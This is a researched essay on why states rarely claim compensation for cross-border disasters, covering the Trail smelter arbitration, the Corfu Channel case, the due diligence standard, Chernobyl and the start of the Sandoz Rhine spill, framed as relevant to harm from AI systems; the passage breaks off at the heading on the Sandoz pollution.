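# Why states rarely claim compensation for cross-border disasters, and what this means for an AI catastrophe

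## How one state can claim against another for damage that crosses a border

Transboundary harm is damage that an activity in one state does in another, as when smoke from a smelter drifts over a border or a chemical spill runs down a shared river. Customary international law consists of the unwritten rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. One of them, the no-harm rule, obliges every state not to let activities under its control cause significant damage in other states. Hardly any government disputes this rule, yet governments whose people have suffered such damage rarely demand compensation from the government across the border. None brought a claim against the Soviet Union after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. A year later, the American law professor Linda Malone wrote in *The Chernobyl Accident* that the Soviet Union was "certainly responsible"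 under international law and that enforcement was "virtually impossible". An AI system that a company builds or runs in one country could do damage in many others, and their governments would start from the same rules and the same record of few claims.

The source state is the one where the harmful activity takes place, and an affected state is one that suffers the damage. An interstate claim is one government's formal demand for reparation from another, made through diplomacy, arbitration or a court. Much of the law on such claims goes back to a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter in British Columbia.

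### The Trail smelter

The smelter stood at Trail, in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles from the border with Washington State. The history that follows comes largely from the arbitrators' decisions in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). A private firm, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, had run the plant since 1906. In the mid-1920s it raised two stacks to 409 feet and greatly increased production. By 1930 the plant was emitting 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day, and the fumes drifted down the valley over American farms and forest.

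A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid a number of farmers over about two years. In August 1928 local people formed a Citizens' Protective Association, whose articles forbade members to settle without the written consent of a majority of its board. Private settlements stopped, perhaps for that reason.

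The United States had already raised the matter with Ottawa in June 1927. The following year both governments referred it to the International Joint Commission, a standing body of Americans and Canadians that could investigate and make non-binding recommendations. The Commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. The commissioners wanted the money held in trust for the people who had suffered the damage, and wanted the company to keep building the acid plants that would remove sulphur from its smoke. They recommended no compensation for the trade that local businesses said they had lost, or for the county's lost taxes, because they thought such claims "too remote and indefinite".

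In February 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing. After two more years of correspondence, the two governments signed a convention on 15 April 1935. Canada agreed to have the $350,000 paid, and the money arrived that November. Three arbitrators (an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman) were to decide whether the smelter had done further damage since the start of 1932, what indemnity was due for it, and how the plant should operate in future. Later accounts sometimes confuse this tribunal with the Joint Commission. Van Dyke (2006), for example, says in *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused by Nuclear Activities* that the Joint Commission arbitrated the dispute and held Canada liable for more than $350,000. The Joint Commission could not hold anyone liable, and the sum was due only because Canada agreed to it.

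The United States asked the arbitrators for about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 they awarded $78,000, less than four per cent of that, with $16,000 for timberland and $62,000 for other land. They found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock or damaged property in the town of Northport. They refused compensation for traders whose customers had grown poorer, because that loss was "too indirect, remote and uncertain". The United States had also claimed for a violation of its sovereignty, but the only expense it listed for this was what its agencies had spent investigating the fumes, and the arbitrators did not read the convention as covering such costs. Neither government had surveyed the timber as it stood on 1 January 1932, so nobody could measure directly how much the fumes had destroyed since.

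Lawyers mostly remember the second decision, of 11 March 1941. It awarded no money, because the arbitrators found that the smelter had done no damage between October 1937 and October 1940. They still had to decide whether the smelter must refrain from doing damage in future. They knew of no international ruling on air pollution, so they relied on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states over sewage and smelter smoke. They drew from those cases the rule that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state.

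The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence", which excluded minor nuisances, and the injury was established by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in an ordinary civil suit. In one of the borrowed cases, for example, New York tried to stop New Jersey's plans to discharge sewage into New York Bay, but lost because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether the sewage would harm the water.

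The arbitrators then held Canada responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran it, and set permanent rules for its operation.

The case is a weaker precedent for compensation than its fame suggests. The arbitrators wrote in 1938 that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, so the $78,000 award did not depend on the rule they announced three years later. That rule governed only the smelter's future operation, and Canada had not contested the principle behind it. The arbitrators also explained why two neighbours might accept this sort of judgment. An American company could one day injure Canadian interests, so both countries had reason to want proven claims paid and unproven ones refused.

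### From fumes to a general duty

The Trail rule covered only fumes, but eight years later the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, stated a duty that was not limited to them. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu strait, with serious loss of life. Nobody established who had laid the mines, but the court's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) still went against Albania, by eleven votes to five according to the summary in the court's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The judges held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. They found that Albania must have known about the minefield, and that its coastal command had almost two hours to warn the approaching ships but did nothing.

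In applying the word "knowingly", the judges refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. But they recognised that a government's exclusive control there keeps the victim away from the evidence, so they let the victim rely on inference. The Court's experts ran a blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night. They could see and hear it from the post, which made it very hard to believe that the minelayers had passed unnoticed.

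The best-known wording of the duty is Principle 21 of the declaration adopted at the 1972 United Nations conference on the environment in Stockholm. Under it, each state has a sovereign right to exploit its own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities within its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. The declaration was not a treaty, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice described the general obligation as part of international law. Principle 21 concerns the environment, so the closer authority for other kinds of damage is Corfu Channel, a case about harm to ships and sailors.

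### Due diligence and strict liability

Principle 21 leaves open what happens when a government has taken every reasonable precaution and damage still occurs. Under a duty of due diligence, a state that took proper care to prevent harm is not in breach, even if harm follows. Under strict liability, the liable party must pay for the damage even if no one was at fault.

Suppose a private fertiliser plant stands two miles from a border. The source state licensed it after a proper risk assessment and holds it to international standards. When state inspectors order a new valve, the company fits one. Three months later the valve fails because of a flaw in the metal that no inspection would have found. The government warns its neighbour within minutes, but a cloud of ammonia crosses the border and destroys crops and cattle worth $30 million. The source state owes nothing if its duty is one of due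 diligence, but if it is strictly liable, it owes the full $30 million however careful it was.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, spent much of three decades considering whether states should accept the stricter rule. Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju, its last lead drafter on the subject, recounts the history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). In 1978 the Commission made harm from lawful activities a separate topic, because the existing law of state responsibility required a state to make good damage only if it had broken international law. Julio Barbosa, who led the drafting from 1985 to 1996, at first proposed that the source state should be strictly liable. Opponents replied that the activities were lawful. Developing countries, with the Bhopal gas disaster in India in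 mind, also worried that a government might host a plant that a foreign multinational controls and have no means of judging its risks.

Barbosa eventually divided liability between the state, which would be liable for a failure of diligence, and the operator (the company or body running the activity), which would pay without proof of fault. The International Law Commission completed articles on prevention in 2001 and principles on the allocation of loss in 2006, and the General Assembly took note of both. The no-harm rule remains a duty of care unless states accept strict liability for themselves by treaty, as they have for damage that falling space objects do on the ground.

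On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice confirmed in an advisory opinion on climate change that a state incurs responsibility when it fails to take the measures within its power to prevent significant harm. A state does not incur responsibility "simply because the desired result is not achieved", according to the United Nations text of the opinion. The General Assembly had requested the opinion, and the judges were unanimous, which had happened only four times before in the Court's advisory work, according to the American Society of International Law. Advisory opinions are not binding, but *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes this one as authoritative guidance.

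The judges also set out what diligence requires. A government must have legislation and enforce it against private companies as well as public bodies. It must seek out the relevant science, assess risks beforehand, act on plausible warnings without waiting for certainty, and where necessary notify and consult the states at risk. The more likely and serious the harm, and the greater the state's means, the more care it must take. For climate change the judges called the standard "stringent", and *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) summarises it as a duty on states to do their utmost. The Court also rejected some governments' argument that the no-harm rule covers only direct damage from one country to another.

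A rich state that hosts a very dangerous activity will therefore find it harder to show that it took enough care than if the same standard applied to every state and activity. The stricter standard does not help the owners of the dead cattle, because their neighbour's government took every precaution available.

### What the claimant must show

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the framework that courts use. To establish responsibility, a claimant state must show that the conduct is attributable to the other state and that it breached an international obligation. To get money, it must also prove that the breach caused its loss and how large the loss was. The fertiliser plant example can illustrate these requirements if we now assume that the inspectors had not visited for six years.

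1. **Attribution.** The claimant must point to conduct of the state itself. The leak was the company's doing, but the inspectorate is an organ of the state, and its inaction counts as the state's own. The 2025 opinion takes this approach to private emitters of greenhouse gases, where the conduct in question is the government's failure to regulate them. Private ownership of the plant is thus less of an obstacle than it looks.

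2. **Breach.** The inspectors' absence has to fall short of the care due from a government with those means and facing that risk. Most of the proof will sit in the source state's ministries and in the company's files. Corfu Channel helps here, since it allows inference where direct evidence is out of reach.

3. **Causation.** The Court requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The wrongful act is the missing inspection, so it is not enough to trace the ammonia to the plant. If the valve had been visibly corroding, an inspector would have caught it and the claim is strong. If the flaw was invisible, six years of neglect may have made no difference, and the source state could be in breach and still owe no compensation. The judges added in 2025 that other contributing causes do not excuse a state from reparation, but that a court may not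 simply presume the link.

4. **Amount.** Dead cattle and spoiled crops have a price. On the Trail precedent, a shopkeeper whose customers were ruined would probably get nothing. Damage to the environment itself is compensable, and where the loss is certain but its size is not, a court may exceptionally award a round sum on equitable grounds.

A government that can prove all this still has no court to go to unless the other government has consented. A state can consent through a special agreement after the dispute arises, an earlier treaty, or a standing declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In the Trail dispute, almost eight years passed between the first American note and the convention that created the tribunal. Britain took the Corfu dispute to the Court on its own, after the Security Council had recommended that both governments do so. Albania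 objected, lost on that point in March 1948, and then signed a special agreement. At the end of the hearings, it still denied that the judges had the power to set the amount of compensation. If a source state refuses to appear before any court and no earlier commitment binds it, the affected state is left with diplomacy.

### The routes to compensation

An interstate claim is only one of the ways in which money can reach people whom a cross-border accident has hurt.

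| Route | Who pays | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate claim | The source state | Proof of breach, causation and loss; consent, if a court or tribunal is to decide |
| Suit against the operator | The company or body running the activity | A national court willing to hear the case, that country's rules on fault, and a defendant with money |
| Negotiated settlement | The source state or the operator | Agreement on a sum; the legal questions can stay open |
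| Ex gratia payment | Usually the source state | Willingness to pay while accepting no legal duty to do so |
| Payment by the victims' own government | Taxpayers in the affected state | Domestic law, or a political decision |

In practice, a dispute can go through more than one route. In the Trail case, the company first settled with individual farmers, then the two governments agreed on $350,000, and finally arbitrators made an award. The agreement and the award totalled $428,000, more than four-fifths of it from the agreement.

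An interstate claim also belongs to the government, not to the victims. The Trail arbitrators stressed that they were not ruling on the claims of individuals, and they used individuals' losses only as a convenient scale for what Canada owed the United States. Victims therefore depend on their government both to bring the claim and to pass on the proceeds. They can sue the operator themselves under civil liability, the duty of a company or person to pay damages under national law, without showing that any government did wrong. In the version of the ammonia leak with the hidden flaw, the source state owes nothing, but the company may well owe the full $30 million if the law that applies to it imposes strict liability, though it may not have enough money to pay.

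Compensation from the victims' own government is usually the easiest to arrange, because it requires neither foreign consent nor proof that a foreign government was at fault. But it moves the loss onto the taxpayers of a country that did nothing to cause it. The government can then try to recover the money from the source state. Malone records that West Germany faced these costs in the spring of 1986, when its domestic law required it to compensate its farmers for the damage from Chernobyl.

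## Chernobyl, 1986: why no government claimed against the Soviet Union

At 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, explosions blew the roof off the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The operators were using a scheduled shutdown to test whether a turbine could supply the plant with emergency power while it kept spinning after they cut off its steam. They had turned off the emergency cooling, pulled out nearly all the control rods and let the reactor's heat output fall to about 200 megawatts, a level at which they were not allowed to run it. The reactor had no containment structure, so the graphite in its core burned in the open, and radioactive material escaped into the air for about ten days.

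The Soviet government announced nothing that weekend. On Monday a worker at a Swedish nuclear power station walked past a radiation detector and set off its alarm, and Swedish experts soon worked out most of what had happened. Even the CIA heard about the accident from Sweden before it heard from Moscow, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). Contaminated air reached West Germany on 29 April. The federal government told parliament that November that radiation at ground level had risen to twice the natural level in the north and up to ten times in the south (Bundesregierung, 1986). Soviet experts gave a full account only at the end of August, at a Vienna meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear power.

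Outside the Soviet Union, most of the losses that could be given a figure were in food. The European Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe, and Malone, who collected the first estimates from news agencies, puts the cost to Poland at $1 million for May 1986 alone. Italian farmers said they were losing $3.3 million a day. The West German government thought its damages might run into billions. West German newspapers thought the same of farm losses, and that Bonn might ask Moscow to pay, according to the CIA's *German Media Reaction Report*, a press digest cabled home by American diplomats. These guesses were made before anyone had counted the losses. By October the federal government had paid out or set aside DM 405 million, about $200 million at the time. That did not cover every loss, but it suggests the first guesses were too high.

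### The demands of 1986

Calls for payment began within two weeks. An Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union in an Italian court for $730, and a Belgian farmer announced he would sue for $1,500. A Dutch insurance company hired a legal institute in The Hague to find out whether anyone could sue. On 15 May the European Parliament called on the Soviet Union to compensate western European farmers. The West German government demanded damages for its farmers, and in July the American state of Oregon said it would bill Moscow $73,000 for testing its air, water and vegetables.

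Of these demands, only West Germany's came from a government that could have made it an interstate claim. The European Parliament had no authority over the Soviet Union. Oregon is not a state in international law, so any claim for its $73,000 would have had to come from the US federal government.

The two farmers faced a different problem, state immunity, the rule that a national court will not normally try a foreign state for its official acts. Many countries make an exception for commercial activity, and a farmer could have argued that generating electricity is commercial. But even if he had won the case, he could hardly have enforced the judgment without Soviet cooperation. Neither man is likely to have received anything. Twenty years later, Van Dyke found no Soviet offer of compensation to victims in the more distant countries.

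### What a claim would have rested on

The case against the Soviet Union was strong on attribution and breach, the first two things a claimant must show. Unlike the smelter at Trail, which a private company had owned, Chernobyl belonged to the Soviet state, whose employees had designed it and were running it on the night of the accident.

The Soviet Union itself provided evidence of carelessness. Its report to the Vienna meeting blamed the staff for bringing the reactor into an impermissible condition, in which its power could surge out of control. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, knew by then that the staff were only partly to blame. On 3 July Boris Shcherbina, who led the official inquiry, had told its members that reactors of this type, known as RBMKs, were "potentially dangerous" by design. He reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns at Soviet power units over the latest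 five-year plan, 381 of them at nuclear stations with RBMKs. Foreign governments could not read the minutes of that meeting, which Savranskaya published in English in 2020, but from the end of August 1986 any of them could have used the Soviet report to argue a failure of due diligence.

A government could also have complained that the Soviet Union said nothing during the first weekend. Within weeks of the accident, Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* that, under the reasoning of the Corfu Channel judgment, a state owes its neighbours timely notice, with enough information for them to judge the risk and protect themselves. Moscow had two days to warn Sweden, while Albania had only about two hours to warn the British ships in the Corfu Channel case.

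One difficulty was that the Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents. The Paris Convention of 1960 covered much of western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 was open to every country.

Soviet membership in either convention would have been of limited help. Both conventions impose strict liability on the operator of the plant, not on the state, and in most cases they gave victims ten years to sue. The Vienna Convention let a country cap the operator's liability at as little as $5 million per accident. *Actions by One State Against Another for Transboundary Pollution* (Clarke, Glos and colleagues, 1990) quotes the convention's jurisdiction clause, which allows claims only in the courts of the country where the accident happened. Malone incorrectly describes the convention as giving jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the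 damage occurred. A Welsh sheep farmer would therefore have had to sue in a Soviet court for a share of a very small sum. Even that would have required Britain and the Soviet Union to belong to the same convention, and Britain was in the Paris system.

Without a treaty, a claimant would have had to rely on customary international law, and lawyers disagreed about what it required. Malone thought the Soviet Union was certainly responsible. Phillip Trimble of the UCLA law school told the Los Angeles Times that many international lawyers would like such a principle to exist, but that it was not established law. Clarke and colleagues, writing for the Law Library of Congress, reported that the vast majority of scholars saw no general rule making a state liable for pollution damage from sources on its territory, and doubted that the Soviet Union would ever reimburse anyone.

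Governments also had no court in which to bring a claim, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Even if a case had reached the Court and the Soviet Union had lost, it could have vetoed enforcement in the Security Council. The United States could not easily object to the Soviet position, because it had withdrawn its own acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction in October 1985, after the Court took up Nicaragua's case against it.

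The last difficulty was that most of the losses were precautionary costs, meaning money that people spent or lost to avoid harm. Farmers ploughed in spinach and kept cows in the barn because the authorities wanted to keep radiation doses low, and Polish exporters lost customers because the European Community closed its border to them. Birnie and Boyle, whose standard textbook Van Dyke quotes at length, thought it unclear whether liability covered such costs.

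The Soviet government took advantage of this. It offered nothing, questioned whether its neighbours' precautions had been necessary, and maintained that they had suffered little or no damage. It could have cited West Germany's own official findings in support. In November 1986 the West German government told parliament that radiation in the country had never come near the threshold of acute danger. Its experts had at first estimated the extra lifetime dose at about what a person receives from nature in one year, and later measurements pointed to a clearly lower figure. The government expected no detectable rise in cancer. It also admitted that authorities in West Germany and abroad had set different limits and given the public conflicting advice, which would have given the Soviet Union grounds to question which of those limits had been necessary.

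Governments could fairly reply that they had to choose their precautions in the first days of May, when Moscow was telling them almost nothing, and that a state that withholds the facts is badly placed to complain that others were too careful. Some of the doses were also low because of the precautions. But this reply justifies only reasonable caution, so a tribunal would have had to examine each measure that local authorities took.

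### How each government decided

In May 1986 Swedish officials looked into suing and thought they probably could not. Van Dyke quotes a letter of December 1987 in which the Swedish embassy in London explained the government's position. Sweden believed that customary international law contained principles that "might be invoked to support a claim against the USSR", but it found the issues legally and technically complex and had given priority to "endeavours of another nature".

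Sweden had reasons both for and against making a claim. It ran a dozen reactors, so a precedent that made states pay for nuclear accidents might one day have cost it a great deal. But acid rain from British power stations was falling on Sweden, and the same precedent would have helped it in a claim against Britain.

In June 1986, British ministers were considering a claim but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might use one against Britain, according to a news agency report that Malone cites. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, the Foreign Office minister Lynda Chalker told MPs on 1 July that the government was studying the question. When V. S. Murakhovsky, a senior Soviet agriculture official, visited Britain that month, the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, told him about British farmers' losses, according to Hansard (1986), and the foreign secretary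 told him that Britain would wish to reserve its rights.

Britain formally reserved its right to claim compensation on 10 July 1986, which kept a claim open without making one. Ministers said that any formal claim would have to wait until they knew the full extent of the damage (Hansard, 1986). In October 1989 a minister referred MPs back to that answer (Hansard, 1989). In 1991 the prime minister confirmed that no compensation had arrived and noted that the Soviet Union was not a party to the liability conventions (Hansard, 1991).

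In January 1996 Jopling, who had by then left the government, asked a question that drew a fuller explanation. His colleague Nicholas Bonsor replied, in Hansard (1996), that the government had concluded it was "unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims". Bonsor added that no convention had bound the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, and that Russia and Ukraine could not become liable for the 1986 accident by joining one afterwards.

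Bonsor did not mention Britain's own exposure to claims from other countries. Van Dyke quotes Philippe Sands, another leading writer on environmental law, who lists three disputes that complicated the British position. They concerned the acid rain, waste discharged into the Irish Sea from the nuclear site at Windscale (now Sellafield), and damage that Australia alleged from British nuclear weapons tests there in the 1950s. A country with that record had good reason to avoid arguing that states must pay for radioactive contamination abroad. It is hard to tell how much this influenced ministers, because the reasons they gave in public would have been sufficient without it.

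West Germany had been the most vocal government in May, but it was the first to give up on a claim. The federal government reported in November that international bodies were still examining whether claims against the Soviet Union existed, how far they went and how they could be enforced. Moscow refused to recognise any such claim, and Bonn could not go to any tribunal without Soviet agreement. The government therefore focused on improving the international liability system and bringing in countries outside the existing conventions. West Germany had 21 nuclear plants, and in the same report the government described nuclear power as responsible and necessary. It did not give this as a reason for holding back, but Birnie and Boyle count nuclear states' reluctance to set a precedent among the main reasons no government claimed.

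That reluctance cannot explain why Austria made no claim. Austria had no nuclear industry to protect. Its voters had decided in 1978 not to start up the country's only nuclear power station. Austrian farmers urged their government to sue, and they also sought nearly $5.5 million from the government itself, which they blamed for failing to control vegetable sales. Norway and Denmark had no nuclear power stations either, and Norway, like Sweden, would have welcomed a precedent on acid rain, but neither Norway nor Denmark brought a claim. Poland had lost export income, but it was a Soviet ally whose government depended on Moscow, so it could not realistically demand compensation.

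The Soviet Union would not pay any of these governments, whether or not they had reactors, and no court could compel it to appear. The two reasons the West German government gave therefore explain the lack of claims better than the fear of setting a precedent does. That fear probably made the decision easier for the British government, and perhaps for the Swedish and West German governments.

### Who paid instead

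West Germany compensated its farmers without waiting for any of this. Section 38 of its Atomic Energy Act entitled people to compensation from the state for damage from a nuclear accident abroad, and the interior ministry issued rules for applying it to Chernobyl on 21 May, less than four weeks after the explosion. By October, officials had paid DM 209 million under the Act. Vegetable growers whose losses fell outside the Act received another DM 71 million under a separate hardship scheme. In August, the federal government and the German states agreed on a third scheme for everyone else. The federal government was to pay two-thirds of the cost and had provided DM 125 million by October. Payments under the Act continued on a small scale for decades, in later years to hunters who had shot wild boar too radioactive to sell.

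West Germany paid for a wide range of losses. According to Van Dyke, the payments covered cattle that farmers kept off the grass, vegetables they had to destroy, fruit that nobody would buy although not all of it was contaminated, lost custom at travel firms that specialised in Eastern Europe, seasonal workers' lost work, new sand for playgrounds and cancelled open-air meetings. Van Dyke thinks this list is a good model for what compensation should cover after a nuclear accident, but an international tribunal would probably have rejected much of it. The travel firms, for example, were in much the same position as the traders near the Trail smelter, whose loss the arbitrators had found too remote. West Germans got more from their own taxpayers than they could have expected from the Soviet Union, even if it had agreed to arbitration.

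In Britain the burden fell mainly on hill sheep farmers, because rain had washed radioactive caesium into upland soils and sheep ate it with the grass. Welsh farmers had received over £8.9 million by April 1998 (Brady, 1998, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*). That is about £750,000 a year, a small sum for Britain to recover at the risk of inviting claims against itself over acid rain. The restrictions on sheep lasted far longer than expected in 1986, and the last ended in 2012.

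By far the largest payments went to people inside the Soviet Union. Soviet statements in the first year put the cost of the accident at between 2 and 25 billion roubles, according to the CIA's *Chernobyl'*. The CIA's analysts thought the lowest figure probably covered little more than entombing the reactor, cleaning up the site, and relocating and compensating the evacuees. Van Dyke gives a total of $18 billion for 1986 to 1991, with 35 per cent spent on social assistance and 17 per cent on resettlement.

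When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, damage that had been domestic became transboundary. The plant was now in Ukraine, 12 kilometres from newly independent Belarus, where nearly 70 per cent of the fallout had landed. One estimate put the economic damage to Belarus at $235 billion. Both countries demanded compensation from Russia. Ukraine did so as a victim, although it owned the plant and was still running its other reactors, and Belarus could have made the same demand of Ukraine. Neither demand became a case before an international court.

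Meanwhile, Belarus and Ukraine had to pay for the benefits that Soviet and early Ukrainian law had promised. People who had been exposed to a risk qualified even if they had not fallen ill, and the number eligible across the affected countries grew to seven million. The benefits included free holidays in sanatoria, priority for university places and free public transport for the workers who had cleaned up the site. A United Nations study that Van Dyke quotes describes the benefits as a heavy burden on both national budgets and, by the late 1990s, politically impossible to reduce.

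Western governments eventually paid Ukraine, so money crossed borders in the opposite direction from the one the European Parliament had called for. They wanted the remaining reactors at Chernobyl closed, but Ukraine needed the electricity. According to the legal scholar Justin Mellor, whom Van Dyke cites, Ukraine secured $2.3 billion from Western nations to close the plant and begin a full clean-up. Mellor called this a "polluter gets paid principle". The last reactor shut down in December 2000. For the donors, this was arguably a better use of money than a lawsuit, because it removed a danger to them and did not require anyone to admit fault.

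### What governments agreed on in place of compensation

States reached the first agreements quickly because these covered only future accidents, not Chernobyl. Experts met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and had drafted two conventions by 15 August. The IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September, and 51 countries signed them the same day. The Convention on Early Notification obliges a state to tell others at once, directly or through the IAEA, about a nuclear accident that may affect them. The other convention sets out how states can ask for and give help in a nuclear or radiological emergency.

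Before Chernobyl, the IAEA had issued only voluntary guidelines on accident notification and emergency assistance, in 1984 and 1985, and an attempt at an assistance treaty in the 1960s had failed. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the notification convention was in force by 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention by 26 February 1987. Neither deals with compensation. The notification convention had an effect almost immediately. When a Soviet nuclear submarine had an accident that autumn, Moscow quickly informed the United States and the IAEA, and the West German government took this as a sign that the Soviet government was serious.

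West Germany had also argued in Vienna that the polluter must pay and that the world needed an effective system of nuclear liability. Liability reform took much longer. In 1988 a joint protocol linked the Paris and Vienna conventions, so that victims in a country belonging to one could claim under the other. In 1997 governments amended the Vienna Convention. Parties to the amended convention must make at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights available for each accident (about $400 million when Van Dyke was writing), and its definition of nuclear damage includes environmental harm and the cost of preventive measures. For countries that accepted it, the broader definition removed much of the doubt about whether precautionary costs like those of 1986 could be claimed. A 2004 protocol raised the total compensation available under the Paris system to €1.5 billion.

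These treaties still make the operator liable, in some cases backed by public money, and do not settle what the source state itself owes. Van Dyke considers the sums grossly inadequate and compares them with an estimate of €5,000 billion for a reactor meltdown in Germany. Ukraine joined the Vienna Convention in 1996 and Russia in 2005, too late to help anyone with a claim from 1986.

### What the silence proves about the law

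When dozens of governments suffer a loss and none claims compensation, a lawyer may reasonably ask whether their inaction shows that customary international law imposes no duty to pay.

Birnie and Boyle considered Chernobyl the most telling evidence so far of how states behave after a nuclear accident, and found it hard to reconcile with the views of scholars who favoured strict liability. They concluded that a state is responsible only for a failure of due diligence, "that is for causing avoidable loss only".

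Chernobyl was avoidable. By the Soviet Union's own account, its employees had broken basic operating rules, and its government then kept quiet for two days. If other governments had believed that a careless state must pay and a careful one need not, they should have claimed after Chernobyl, but they did not. So if their failure to claim is evidence against strict liability, it is also evidence against a fault-based rule, and it cannot show that they preferred one to the other. Birnie and Boyle's narrower point, that no government's conduct after Chernobyl supports strict liability, is easier to defend.

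In a textbook that Van Dyke also cites, Nanda and Pring treat the absence of claims as a notable exception to the general practice of states. They attribute it to diplomacy, particularly other nuclear states' wish to avoid a precedent "that could haunt them", and conclude that the exception is not enough to disprove the principle. Their explanation fits Britain well, but not Austria or Norway.

Van Dyke takes the strongest opposing view, arguing that the scale of the programmes for victims at home shows that the Soviet Union, and Russia after it, accepted a strict duty to compensate. But a government that looks after its own citizens is not acting on a duty to other states. By the same reasoning, West Germany's payments to its vegetable growers would show that West Germany was liable for Chernobyl. The Soviet Union offered other countries nothing and denied that they had suffered much damage.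 After 1991, moreover, Belarus and Ukraine paid a large part of the bill.

The conclusions on identifying customary law that the International Law Commission adopted in 2018 offer a more orderly way to assess the governments' silence. Inaction can count as state practice only if it is deliberate. A state's failure to react can also be evidence that it accepts a practice as law, provided that it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. States must also act, or refrain from acting, out of a sense of legal right or obligation, and not merely for convenience or political advantage.

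Sweden, Britain and West Germany each considered a claim and decided against it. There is little evidence that most of the other affected countries made a deliberate choice. Poland had little freedom to react.

The test of reaction makes it harder to read the silence as consent. The Soviet refusal to pay called for a reaction, and two of the three governments did react to the prospect of bearing the loss themselves. West Germany demanded damages. Britain formally reserved its right to claim, which meant it had not accepted that no such right existed, and told Parliament three years later that its position had not changed.

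The governments' failure to claim counts as evidence of customary law only if it came from a belief about what the law required, and their stated reasons don't show such a belief. Sweden thought that the law might well support a claim. West Germany pointed to Soviet refusal and the lack of a tribunal, and Britain to the small chance of being paid. The closest any of them came to a legal concession was Britain's remark that the conventions did not bind Moscow, which does not address customary law. In effect, the three governments were explaining why they would not pursue a debtor who would not pay, without saying that there was no debt. The World Court's predecessor drew the same distinction in the *Lotus* case in 1927. France argued that states other than a ship's own seldom prosecuted anyone over collisions at sea. The judges replied that this showed only that states had often abstained,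 not that they had felt obliged to.

The silence could still hurt later victims. Whoever asserts a customary rule has to show that states follow it, and the worst nuclear accident in history led to no claim, no payment across a border and no official statement that even a careful state would have had to pay. A government that invoked strict liability after a later disaster could not cite Chernobyl in its favour, although its opponent could not fairly argue that the world had rejected the idea in 1986.

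## The Sandoz spill, 1986: how a company paid for the pollution of the Rhine

Six months after Chernobyl, a fire in a Swiss chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine through West Germany and along the French bank down to the Netherlands. The affected governments were in a much better legal position than they had been after Chernobyl. Switzerland was bound by a treaty on chemical pollution of the Rhine, any party to the treaty could start an arbitration without further consent, and nobody doubted that Switzerland could pay an award. Still, no government brought a claim against Switzerland. Sandoz, the Basel company that owned the warehouse, paid for the damage instead.

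### The fire

Warehouse 956 stood on the Sandoz site at Schweizerhalle, an industrial district on the Rhine just above Basel. In *Brandkatastrophe in Schweizerhalle 1986*, Giger (2007) partly blames the building's original use. It was first used to store machinery and only later held farm chemicals, so it had a single internal wall and no adequate smoke detectors or sprinklers. Giger, a chemist at the Swiss water research institute Eawag, worked on the pollution in the months after the fire.

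Police investigators concluded that the fire had probably started when workers packed Prussian blue, a dye. The workers wrapped it in plastic film and sealed the film with a gas burner, which was normal practice at the time. Prussian blue can smoulder without flame or smoke, a property mentioned in published descriptions of the substance, and nobody noticed that the burner had lit it.

Shortly before midnight on 31 October 1986, railway staff saw smoke over the site but did not report it because they thought it was normal, according to Swissinfo's *Schweizerhalle chemical disaster remembered 40 years on*. A police patrol and a Sandoz employee noticed the fire at 12.19 a.m. By the time the fire brigade arrived, the whole building was alight, and nobody at Sandoz could say exactly what was in it. WOZ's *Vierzig Jahre Schweizerhalle* (2026) recounts that Basel's official chemist feared thousands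 of deaths in the worst case.

A neighbouring store held phosgene, a poison gas that armies used in the First World War, so the firefighters tried to put the fire out as fast as they could rather than let the warehouse burn down while they protected the buildings around it. The fire was too hot for foam, so they used water. They had the fire out at 3.40 a.m., by which time 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres of water had run off the site.

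Sandoz had no basin to catch that water. Workers could have sealed the site's drains, a precaution meant for oil spills, but nobody did that night. Giger thinks there was so much water that it would have reached the river anyway. Most of it left through an outlet for clean cooling water, and it turned the Rhine red. Sandoz said at first that the colour came from a harmless dye. This was true, but the dye was in the warehouse to mark highly toxic mercury compounds.

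### How much reached the river

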